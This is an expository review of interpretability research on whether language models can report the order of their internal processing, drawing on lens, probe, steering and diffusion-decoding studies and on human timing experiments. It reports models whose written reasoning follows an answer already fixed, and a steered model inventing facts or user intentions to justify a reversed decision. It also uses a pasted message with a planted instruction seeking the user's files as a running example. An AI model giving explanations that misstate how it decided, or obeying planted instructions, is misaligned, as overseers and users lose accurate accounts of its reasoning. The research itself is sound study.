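A model may use a concept that never takes a reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage that broke off where an adjective had to follow, and put one of two questions before it. When the question asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", so it had used the fact that an adjective was due, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens at any position in the passage. When the question asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" or a related word appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage.

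Likewise, the model continued a story in the past tense without "past" entering the J-space, and the word appeared there only if the model was asked when the events took place. Tests of British spelling, register and tone gave similar results. In all these tests the question came first. Whether a question asked afterwards can recover such a property depends on what information the network kept.

This complicates a report about the pasted message. If the user had begun with "list anything odd in this text", the network might have put the misspelling into reportable form as it read the name. A request for a summary might not have that effect. Some reactions do enter the J-space without being asked for. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said the pain was gone, "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared there while the model was still reading the sentence. A planted instruction is probably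 more likely than a missing letter to enter this way, and the order in which things become reportable would then depend partly on how much they matter to the assistant.

A word appearing in the J-space doesn't prove that the network has detected what the word names. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. They measured the word "python" in the lens and also used a probe for real Python code, with the J-space component removed from the probe. Across four such properties, the instruction raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. However, when a sentence really was in the past tense, the word "past" ranked far down the lens's list. The onset of the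 word and the onset of the property can therefore mark different events.

The paper's experiment with languages is closer to noticing something odd. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the passage contained a stray French sentence, the model still reported that the language switched partway through, even though the J-space now labelled the surrounding text as French too. So the network can detect an anomaly without relying on the representation it uses to name what it read. If the planted instruction works like the stray sentence, the model could start "noticing" it and become able to say what it was at different times,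 even within one reply.

### The order of intermediate steps

The clearest evidence of order across layers comes from problems in which one step depends on the result of another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. At "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the lower layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers "edly", the rest of the word.

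All of this happened at one token position, where each layer needs the output of the layer below. So if the lens identifies the onsets correctly, "nine" came before "seven" under every computation schedule, whereas the order of two detections at different positions often depends on the schedule.

Opus 4.5, a larger Claude model, solved a longer arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 rose together in the lens's ranking through the lower part of the band, so a lenient threshold would give them nearly the same onset. They separated around layer 71, where 21 reached the top, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

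The researchers checked this order without using the lens. They averaged the activations from many sums in which an intermediate result had a given value. They then used the difference between two such averages to replace one value with another at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer around layer 71 but not at lower or higher layers. Replacing 42 changed it around layer 79, and replacing 49 changed it only in the last few layers. Each replacement therefore changed the answer only in a limited range of layers, and those ranges came in the order the arithmetic requires.

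Swapping numbers in Sonnet 4.5 confirmed that the network used these numbers in further calculations. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favor 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 pushed it towards 70, which is 63 + 7. But replacing the 4 or the 17 in the J-space had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition took place outside the J-space. If models report from the J-space, Sonnet might be able to report accurately that 21 came before 42 without having access to how it got 21.

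In 2024, Biran and colleagues studied two-step factual questions, such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They found that models identified the performer in lower layers and then worked out the spouse in higher ones, which is why feeding a late result back into an earlier layer could correct wrong answers. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) then traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *J-Space: Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?* (2026) recounts that work and compares it with the newer work.

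Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacing the hidden step redirected the answer 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also tested whether the vector for "spider" already partly encodes "eight", which would mean there are no separate steps to put in order. They swapped either the hidden step or the answer at different depths and compared the effects. Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17 percent earlier, at the median. If these swaps had worked only by introducing the answer, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth.

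Nanda considers a subtler version of the objection. To find the capital of the country that makes champagne, a network might work out in parallel that the answer is related to France and that it should be a capital. Adding the two together would give Paris without the network first identifying the country. Nanda finds this unlikely for Claude because of the difference in depth.

The evidence was weaker when Nanda's team tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden step, possibly because the questions Qwen could solve were too easy. The arithmetic and poetry results didn't replicate at all. Nanda thinks errors in the experiments or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain those failures.

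Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page, which lets visitors try the lens on open models, reports that Qwen answers the spider question correctly without writing any reasoning. The model can therefore do the task internally, but a right answer doesn't show whether "spider" formed before "eight". There is good evidence that it did in Claude, but for smaller models researchers have to check the order question by question.

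### How fixed the stages are

Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into a "sensory" region in roughly the first third, the workspace band, and a short "motor" region that prepares the next word. Several measurements change at about the same depths. For example, the lens's top-ranked word tends to stay the same across neighboring token positions within the band, but not below or above it.

The band also has some internal order. Neurons in the multilayer perceptrons tend to read from the J-space in the lower part of the band and write to it in the upper part. In one experiment, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it. After researchers removed "France" from the lower part of the band, the model could still name the country when asked. But when asked for a country the sentence was *not* describing, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Removing "France"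 from the upper part made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. The model therefore began to use the concept for holding back the word in earlier layers than for saying it.

Words for a mental operation also tend to appear in earlier layers than words for its content. The lens gives "thinking" or "calculate" before "orange" or "seven". Nanda's team found something similar in Qwen. After a line that might have been verse, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", followed by "song" or "poem". Nanda calls these results preliminary.

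These findings don't show that every concept follows the same timetable across layers. Gurnee and colleagues say that the boundaries are more gradual in some models and that sampling only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are. In Qwen, Nanda saw two or three overlapping bands where the paper had found one. The LessWrong post reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

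The order of steps also depends on the task. In Nanda's account of "Michael Jordan", the network looks up the sport, the city and other facts at the name, before it has read which fact the sentence needs. A model that claimed to have understood the question first and then recalled the sport would be reporting the wrong order. The coarse division into regions seems fairly safe to assume for Claude, but we can't use it to determine whether a misspelling or a planted instruction came first, since either could enter at many points within the band.

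### Depth as a stand-in for time

It would help to know whether the order of processing across a model's layers resembles the order of processing in a human mind. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache are well placed to compare the two in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, because they helped develop the theory that inspired the J-space work. According to this theory, specialized brain processes run in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these processes, including those that produce speech.

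In the brain, this entry takes time. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, local activity either dies away or amplifies itself and spreads in an all-or-nothing burst called ignition. Loops between brain regions then sustain the activity. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that layer depth could mimic these dynamics, since successive layers carry out serial computations, such as the steps of mental arithmetic. The suggestion has some merit, because a stack of layers can imitate a looping network for as many steps as it has layers, and in both systems a concept needs some processing before it becomes reportable.

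Dehaene and Naccache's first reservation is that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The experiment with mixed countries, which Gurnee and colleagues added after an early draft of the commentary, partly addresses this. Dehaene and Naccache also expected contents to compete for entry, and the new results show some competition. When Claude copied a sentence while holding a topic in mind and solving a sum, the topic and the computed answer rarely appeared at the same token. Two topics, however, shared tokens about as often as chance would predict. Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

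They regard the lack of recurrence as a key difference. A transformer has no loops within its pass through the layers, so it can't sustain a thought or start one by itself, although each new token does give it another pass. The analogy also fails for pairs of events at different token positions. All events in a brain share one timeline, so in principle one can always ask which of two ignitions came first, whereas depth in a transformer starts again at every token. "Nine" and "seven" at the same position form a sequence much like one in time, but an instruction at layer 16 of position 800 and a misspelling at layer 24 of position 100 don't form such a sequence.

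### What a report about layers would have to track

A report about layers can still be true of those two detections if it describes how much processing each one took. In the earlier example, the misspelling is decodable at layer 6 and reportable at layer 24, while the instruction is decodable at layer 12 and reportable at layer 16. It is true that the instruction took fewer layers to become reportable, but false that it took fewer layers to detect. A model that tracked the order would need an internal state that depends on the relevant pair of onsets.

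The strength of the two concepts doesn't show which came first, since the instruction might leave a strong trace because it arrived early or only because it is alarming.

The network has better evidence of the order in the difference between what attention can read at layer 17 and at layer 25. From position 800 onwards, attention at layer 17 can read the instruction in reportable form but not yet the misspelling, while attention at layer 25 can read both. To use this difference, the network would have to carry the result of the layer 17 reading up to a later layer, compare it with the layer 25 reading, and put the outcome into reportable form in the few layers that remain or at a later token. None of the experiments above tests whether any model does this.

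The best-established sequences are poor tests of whether a model tracks its own processing. If a model reports that it reached 21 before 42, or identified the spider before counting its legs, it is probably right about the order across its layers. But anyone who understands the problem could give the same order, because the second step depends on the first. Evidence of tracking would have to come from pairs like the misspelling and the instruction, where neither logic nor the text determines which became reportable at the lower layer.

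Finally, the model would have to attach the order to the right items. Gurnee and colleagues note that their lens treats the J-space as a loose collection of words and doesn't show how the model binds them together. A readout containing "first", "injection" and "typo" would look the same whether the model represented the injection or the typo as first.

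## When answers and decisions form as the text unfolds

When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, the order of the text implies an order of processing, even if the model never uses the word "first". Suppose a user asks whether a pasted message is suspicious. The model writes that one line addresses AI assistants, that the line asks for the user's files, that the outside address is unfamiliar, and finally that the answer is yes. Most readers will assume that the model weighed the reasons and then decided. The text implicitly reports that order, and the report is false if the answer was already determined before the model wrote the first reason.

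Although two things a model detects in a prompt often have no fixed order of detection, its decoding steps do happen in a fixed order. Whatever the model computes at the start of its reply therefore comes before its later reasoning, however the computation is scheduled. It is harder to define what counts as the model having decided on an answer.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming poetry is a convenient test because the rhyme comes at the end of the line but constrains everything before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have chosen one before starting the line and written towards it.

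To find out, the researchers built a cross-layer transcoder, a stand-in for the model's multilayer perceptrons whose features often match recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline before the second line. The researchers then suppressed those features and injected one for "green" at one token position at a time. Only the intervention at the newline affected the last word.

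So if Claude reported that it had "rabbit" in mind before it wrote "His hunger", it would be right, even though "rabbit" appears later in the text. It would overstate the case if it said it had already decided on "rabbit", since "habit" was active too. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the transcoder missed some features or that the model doesn't always plan.

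Smaller models may not plan rhymes at all. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that injecting a planned word made Claude end its line with that word in 70 percent of cases across 25 poems, and then tries a similar intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In these models, intervening at the newline had no effect on the rhyme. The intervention worked only right next to the rhyme word, as one would expect from improvisation. When the models had a whole line to write, a word injected at the newline became the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme.

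Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, which could miss a feature that represents a plan in some other way. But one of the tests doesn't use features and instead copies the newline's entire residual stream, at every layer, from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The newline doesn't seem to hold a plan in these models, though a plan could still be at another position, such as the last word of the previous line.

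Size probably explains part of the difference. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme of the second line and the words leading up to it in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What’s the plan?*, also found that steering altered the words leading up to a rhyme, using much simpler methods on many models.

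A model can choose a rhyme early without writing the rest of the line to fit it. The Qwen3 experiment tested this by giving the models the altered middle of the line without the steering. They returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, so the altered words did little to lead them to the new one. If one of these models claimed that it picked the rhyme and then built the line around it, the evidence would support the claim that the rhyme came first but give little support to the claim that the model built the line around it.

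### Before the first word of reasoning

Poems don't contain arguments, so they say little about whether a model decides before it gives its reasons. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, examined a decision that AI agents make constantly, which is whether to call a tool such as a weather lookup. They recorded activations from two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first token of reasoning, and trained probes to predict whether the model would end up calling a tool. (The design recalls Libet's experiment on the timing of human decisions.)

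The probes' scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. Scores dipped early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early and final readings agreed more than 80 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

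However, a probe at the end of the prompt could do well by detecting a property of the prompt rather than the decision. One of the two benchmarks mixes requests that match an available tool with requests that don't. Once a network has encoded that no available tool suits the request, it has encoded the main reason for its decision, and a probe can't easily distinguish that reason from the decision itself.

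Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decision. They averaged the model's activations before reasoning in cases where it went on to call a tool, then subtracted the average for cases where it didn't. Applying this vector at the highest strengths reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the vector was added or subtracted. (The paper's abstract gives 7 to 79 percent.) A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task didn't reverse any decisions.

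This shows that the direction influences the decision, but not when the model decides. The researchers derived the vector from activations before the reasoning, yet they applied it throughout the prompt and the reply, so it also affected every step of the reasoning. To isolate its effect before the reasoning, they would have had to apply it only there.

The experiment is more convincing as evidence that the written order reveals little. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it with a vector, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 such reversals by Qwen, and they attributed 53 to invented facts, values or user intentions. The reasons still came before the decision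 in the text, although the vector had produced the change.

Another way to look for early decisions is to interrupt the model. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends it, and made the model answer at once. This showed what answer the model would have given at each point. Averaged over all their datasets, Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32 percent of questions, and wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning after the last change.

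The average combines tasks with very different results. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer never changed for Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model run at its high reasoning setting.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

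The paper's title describes tool choice fairly well but poorly describes mathematics with numeric answers, where Qwen's answer changed on about four questions in five. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied the choice of whether to use a tool rather than which one, but their results still come from a kind of choice that models seem to make unusually early.

Even if a model gives the same answer at every interruption, it may not have decided early. Someone who guesses B, checks the working and confirms B would also answer B every time, but we wouldn't say they had decided before checking. Datta and colleagues do show that much of the later text was unnecessary for the answer. When they used a probe to determine when to stop, Qwen3-4B generated about 500 fewer tokens per question, and its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

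Researchers sometimes also cite early predictions of success as evidence that a model forms its answer early. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations after four tokens of reasoning to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. Because the probe predicts whether the answer will be right rather than what it will be, this result doesn't show that the model has already formed an answer. A teacher can often predict that a pupil will get a hard sum wrong before the pupil has any answer in mind.

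### Readable answers that are not decisions

Probing for the answer partway through the reasoning can also mislead. Models often write out candidate answers as they reason, and the network must represent each candidate just before writing it. A probe could detect that representation, and researchers could mistake it for a decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, their probe identified that answer with an accuracy of .182, close to the .18 or so expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to .393 four tokens before the answer and .857 one token before. On these puzzles, high probe accuracy mainly meant that the model was about to write the answer.

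They then looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet mentioned the right one. A probe that predicted the candidate about to appear scored .966, compared with .234 for guessing. A probe that predicted the final answer scored .221, compared with .186 for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In a follow-up, they replaced the activation at such a token with one from just before a different candidate's name. The next name changed accordingly in 70 percent of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent with no replacement.

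The low score for the final answer could mean that the probe was too weak, so Han and colleagues tested the probe by adding the answer's own vector to the activations. The probe detected it at a tenth of full strength, with an accuracy of .317. This makes a strong signal of that form unlikely, but the network might encode its eventual answer in another form.

They also found a clear exception when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The final answer was much easier to read than the option about to appear. The probe for the final answer beat a baseline of always picking the most common letter by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next option. It was 40 points above the baseline even before any option had appeared in the reasoning. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80 percent of the time and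 the correct one 12 percent, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer.

Han and colleagues can't say which difference between the two experiments matters, since the model, task, probe and positions all changed. The most plausible explanation is that the model has to work through the puzzles to reach an answer. At the end of the puzzle prompt, their probe found no sign of the answer, and Llama did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately. A model may be able to recall the answer to a knowledge question while reading it, which would let a probe detect the answer early. This explanation would also fit the gap between tool choice and numeric answers in the interruption experiment.

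Even a simple choice between acting and not acting can form late. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of .664, hardly better than the .631 of a classifier that saw only the conversation's text. The probe's score stayed at about that level through three quarters of the reasoning and reached .976 at the end. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, a probe predicted the decision at the prompt with an AUROC of .997.

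The high score at the end may partly reflect the text, since the model has written most of its explanation by then and a probe might detect the decision from that. The experiment also covered only 196 examples and measured nothing between the three-quarter mark and the end. On complete conversations, a modest signal did appear before the reasoning. So the decision probably forms late here, though it's unclear exactly when.

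An intervention gives some support to this reading. Mendi and Bent found that keeping the first half of the model's reasoning brought its decisions closer to those it made with all of it than neutral filler did. The effect was modest but reliable. Another probe tested for what was missing from the conversation, such as a definition or a correction. It scored .506 before the reasoning and .335 by the end, compared with .20 for guessing. In this case the network seems to represent the situation first and decide what to do about it later, which is also the order a written explanation would suggest.

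### Defining the moment of commitment

These experiments use different signs of a decision, so they can disagree about the same reply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, offer an exact definition for questions with a fixed set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, they stop at each token $t$ of the reply and calculate how likely the model would be to continue immediately with each answer, in wordings chosen in advance. They then compare the two:

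$$\delta_t = \log p_t(\text{yes}) - \log p_t(\text{no}).$$

$\delta_t$ is positive when "yes" is more likely than "no" and negative when it is less likely. Most of the probability usually goes to further reasoning, but $\delta_t$ depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If we consider only these two answers, "yes" has probability $1/(1+e^{-\delta_t})$.

Let $a_t$ be the answer in the lead at token $t$, $a^*$ the answer the model eventually gives, and $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ the token at which that answer becomes visible. The commitment time is

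$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{\,t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^* \text{ for all } t \le s < \tau_{\text{onset}}\,\}.$$

Commitment occurs at the first token where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and after which it never loses the lead. The researchers set the margin $\gamma$ to 2, which corresponds to a share of about 88 percent. The lead time is the number of tokens from commitment to the visible answer.

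In this example with invented probabilities, the user asks whether the pasted message is suspicious, and the model's "yes" appears at token 8. At token 2, the model would continue with "Verdict: yes" with probability 0.018 and "Verdict: no" with probability 0.002. The share for "yes" is 0.018 out of 0.020, or 90 percent, and $\delta_2 = \log 9 \approx 2.20$. The other rows are calculated the same way.

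| Token | Share for "yes" (invented) | $\delta_t$ | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.20 | yes |
| 2 | 90% | 2.20 | yes |
| 3 | 40% | −0.41 | no |
| 4 | 70% | 0.85 | yes |
| 5 | 92% | 2.44 | yes |
| 6 | 80% | 1.39 | yes |
| 7 | 95% | 2.94 | yes |

The model commits at token 5, three tokens before its answer appears. The margin is large enough at token 2, but "no" takes the lead at token 3. At token 4 the margin is too small. The margin shrinks again at token 6, but after commitment the answer only has to stay in the lead.

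The definition can only be applied in hindsight, because it depends on whether the lead lasts. One can't tell from the numbers at token 2 that the lead won't last, so a model that wrote "I've made up my mind" at that point would be wrong because of a later change. A report written after the answer avoids this problem, provided the model has some way to know how the earlier shares developed.

Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had to fill in a short template of sums before giving a verdict. The model committed on average 17 tokens before its verdict when asked whether the sum of four numbers is even, and 31 tokens before it when asked whether one pair of numbers has a larger sum than another.

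When judging evenness, the model committed to an answer roughly 26 tokens into its reply and gave its verdict after about 43. When comparing sums, it committed only about 5 tokens in, though the verdict came after about 37. This makes sense if it could often guess the larger sum from the size of the numbers but had to do some arithmetic to tell whether a total was even. It answered every evenness question correctly but only 84 percent of the comparisons. In eight comparisons, it committed early to a wrong answer.

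A model can also commit to an answer before stating its verdict but after doing the useful reasoning. In the basic evenness task, half of the lead times were ten tokens or fewer, not much longer than the last two lines of the template. In many of these cases, the model may have committed just as it worked out the total, and so given its reasons and conclusion in the right order.

The measurement also depends on the chosen wordings, and it doesn't identify what causes the answer. When the researchers pushed activations in directions that predicted $\delta_t$, $\delta_t$ moved slightly, but the final answers didn't reliably change. Commitment time is best understood as the point after which the model's preference among given answers stays the same. If a model uses "decided" in this sense when reporting the order of its processing, the report could be checked against commitment time.

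### Answers fixed before the reasoning above them

In models that write from left to right, researchers have to infer when an answer formed. In masked diffusion models, they can observe part of the process directly. These models start with blank positions, predict all of them at each step, and keep some of the predictions, usually the ones with the highest confidence. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) calls a token committed once it is visible and the model never blanks it out again. The decoding log records when each token was committed, regardless of its position in the text.

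A response is answer-first if its answer becomes permanent before the median token of the reasoning displayed above it. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B gave answer-first responses 73.9 percent of the time on a canvas of 512 positions. The answer typically became permanent 23 percent of the way through generation, and the median reasoning token halfway through. The order on the page is misleading in an answer-first response, because at least half of the reasoning appeared after the answer could no longer change.

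The effect depends heavily on the model and the space available. On a canvas of the same size, LLaDA-8B filled in 77 percent of its reasoning positions after the answer, while Dream-7B, which its developers adapted from a left-to-right model, filled in only 2 percent. LLaDA-8B's figure also fell to 2 percent when the canvas was twice as long. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" to the prompt increased the share of LLaDA-8B's responses in which the answer came first from 15.9 to 24.5 percent.

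The order in which a model commits to tokens also affects whether its answer is right. Yeom and colleagues gave three models arithmetic questions with four options and reserved one position for the answer. They kept that position blank until about halfway through generation, and compared this with delaying a reasoning token that would otherwise have been committed at about the same time. Delaying the answer increased accuracy by 2.5 and 2.2 percentage points in two LLaDA models and by 13.9 points in Dream-7B.

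An answer can also appear first in the text but form late. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) prompted models to display the answer before the reasoning. Left-to-right models became much less accurate because they had to write the answer before any reasoning. The diffusion models kept their accuracy. They tended to leave an uncertain answer blank while the reasoning below it settled, so the answer could be among the last parts to become stable.

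Changing a setting can even reverse the order. According to *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Dream fills its canvas roughly from left to right with its default sampler, which adjusts the model's probabilities before choosing a position. Without that adjustment, it fills the canvas from right to left, starting with the tokens that mark the end of the text, and in the paper's example only three tokens of a truncated answer remain. This setting, unlike a server's schedule, determines which tokens are available to the model when it fills in the others, so it can change the response as well as the order.

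Yeom and colleagues stress that the log shows when tokens became permanent, not when the network completed a calculation, and even an answer fixed after a few steps may draw on several full passes over the question. Researchers can still compare the log with a model's claims about order. The finished response doesn't record when each token was fixed. If LLaDA-8B reread its MATH-500 responses and reported that it had fixed each answer after most of the reasoning above it, the report would be wrong for nearly three quarters of them.

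## What research on human reports of timing shows

People also report order, as when a proofreader says that they noticed the planted instruction before the misspelled name. Few readers would doubt such a report. Psychologists test these reports by controlling the events being reported, or by recording brain and muscle activity at the time. They have found that people get the order wrong even in some very simple cases.

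### Which of two stimuli came first

The easiest reports to check are about events outside the person, such as a click and a flash. The experimenter varies the interval between them, and the participant says which came first. Dennett and Kinsbourne write in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that on many tasks people do no better than chance once the interval shrinks to about 50 milliseconds, though the threshold depends on the stimuli.

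One family of models assumes that each signal takes a variable time to reach the point where the brain compares them. Kelber and Ulrich (2024), in *Independent-channels models of temporal-order judgment revisited*, compare several of these models. In a simple version, if stimulus A comes $\Delta$ ms before stimulus B, the probability that a person says "A first" is

$$P(\text{A first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta + b}{\sigma}\right),$$

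where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ measures how much the difference in travel times varies, and $b$ is any constant head start that A has over B. Suppose $\sigma$ is 50 ms. With no head start on either side, the person gets the order right 66 percent of the time when A leads by 20 ms and 98 percent of the time when it leads by 100 ms. If B has a head start of 30 ms, those figures fall to 42 and 92 percent. So a modest bias can make someone wrong more often than right about a short interval while hardly affecting a long one.

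Attention is one source of such a bias. An attended stimulus seems to come earlier than an unattended one, an effect called prior entry. According to *Peripheral Visual Cues*, this effect troubled eighteenth-century astronomers, who had to time what they saw against a signal they heard. Where they directed their attention affected the result.

*Attention and the Speed of Information Processing* argues that prior entry occurs because the unattended stimulus arrives late, not because attention speeds up the attended one, as the name suggests. An order judgment can't distinguish these explanations because it depends only on $b$, the difference in arrival times. A person's report can therefore reveal a bias without revealing which signal caused it.

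People can also use order information that they can't report. Dennett and Kinsbourne cite a 1973 study by Efron in which participants easily told apart sounds, flashes or vibrations that differed only in the order of their two components. The interval between the components could be a fraction of what participants needed to say which came first. Similarly, Claude used a character count to break lines without having put that count into a form it could report.

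### Color and motion out of step

People can perceive changes to a single object in a different order from the one in which they occur. In experiments begun by Moutoussis and Zeki in 1997, participants watch a pattern that alternates between two colors, such as red and green, and between two directions of motion, such as up and down. Both alternations have the same period, but the experimenter shifts one relative to the other. Participants say which color goes with which direction. *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* explains that these pairings should follow the real timing if the brain took equally long to perceive color and direction.

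When a pattern changes color and direction of motion at the same time, people perceive the color change first. *Area V5* puts the discrepancy at about 80 ms, and Arstila (2015), in *Defense of the brain time view*, gives a range of 60 to 100 ms. With a discrepancy of 80 ms, the pattern has to start moving upwards 80 ms before it turns red for the two changes to seem simultaneous.

Arstila argues that the brain processes color faster, and that people report the changes in the order the brain represents them. If so, we can learn about the brain from the reports even though they are wrong about what happened on the screen. In 2002, Nishida and Johnston suggested instead that the brain extracts time markers from the stimuli and matches them up afterwards. It might match the wrong markers because a color change is a simple change, while a reversal of direction is a change in something that was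 already changing. The reported order would then reveal little about which representation formed first.

*Perceptual asynchrony for motion* objects that it isn't clear what a time marker would be in neural terms. Its experiments also produced an asynchrony using motion alone, and altering the moving stimuli changed the size of the asynchrony. These results count against an explanation that relies on a contrast between color and motion. They seem less damaging to the general idea that the brain could work out an order from the content of its signals rather than their arrival times.

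### When the brain represents an event, and when it represents it as happening

Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguish the time when a representation occurs from the time it represents. Their example is the Battle of New Orleans, which British troops fought in January 1815, fifteen days after their government signed a truce in Belgium. Suppose a commander in Calcutta received news of the battle on day 35 and news of the truce on day 40. The commander could still work out the right order from the dates on the letters.

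Brains presumably don't timestamp their signals, but they could use other cues to work out when events happened. An editor can match a film to its soundtrack by sliding one along the other until they fit, and can do this for the third scene before the second. Likewise, the brain could represent "A before B" without first representing A and then representing B. A transformer could too, since a single vector might encode that the instruction came before the misspelling, regardless of which the model detected first.

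The philosopher Hugh Mellor had argued that seeing one event precede another requires seeing the first one first, which makes time unlike color or shape. Dennett and Kinsbourne partly agree. To distinguish a spot moving left from one moving right, some circuit must receive the signals in the right order, at least until it has determined the direction. After that, the result "moving left" can travel to the rest of the brain at any speed, and no later process has to analyze the sequence again.

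Their best-known example is color phi, an illusion that Kolers and von Grünau studied in 1976. A red spot flashes, and 200 ms later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report a single spot that moves across and abruptly turns green halfway. The brain can't represent the change to green until it has detected the green flash, yet people experience the change as happening before the spot reaches the second location.

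This could happen in two ways. The brain might hold back the red spot, add the movement, and only then let the whole sequence become conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this Stalinesque, after the show trials. Or the person might briefly be conscious of two stationary spots before the brain rewrites the memory, which they call Orwellian. A button press wouldn't settle which account is right. If people press as soon as they see red, they respond before the green spot could have affected them, which suggests they were already conscious of the red one. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can reply that the press was an unconscious response.

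Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the two accounts differ only in words, because both give the same description of every report, response and event in the brain. They also argue that there is no fact about which content became conscious first, because there is no single place in the brain where contents become conscious on arrival. They limit these claims to intervals of up to several hundred milliseconds. Over longer intervals, they accept the ordinary distinction between hallucinating something at a party and falsely remembering it afterwards.

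One objection is that a difference can be real even if nobody can detect it. A person either had a fleeting experience of a stationary red spot or didn't, and they may be unable to tell us which only because memory is limited. Another objection is that neuroscience might one day settle the matter. If the all-or-nothing burst that Dehaene and Naccache call ignition marks the start of consciousness, researchers could check whether it happened before the green spot appeared. However, they would first need a reason to equate ignition with consciousness, and the reports they would normally rely on fit both accounts. The distinction between the two kinds of order is useful even if these objections succeed.

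### Timing an intention to move

Inner events are harder to study because the experimenter doesn't control when they happen. Libet, Gleason and colleagues tried to time one of the simplest, the urge to move a hand, in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983). Five people watched a spot circle a dial every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp and arm recorded brain and muscle activity.

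In other series, participants reported when they became aware of actually moving, or of a faint pulse to the skin of the hand. The averages were as follows.

| What participants timed | Average reported time |
|---|---|
| Wanting to move | 204 ms before muscle activity |
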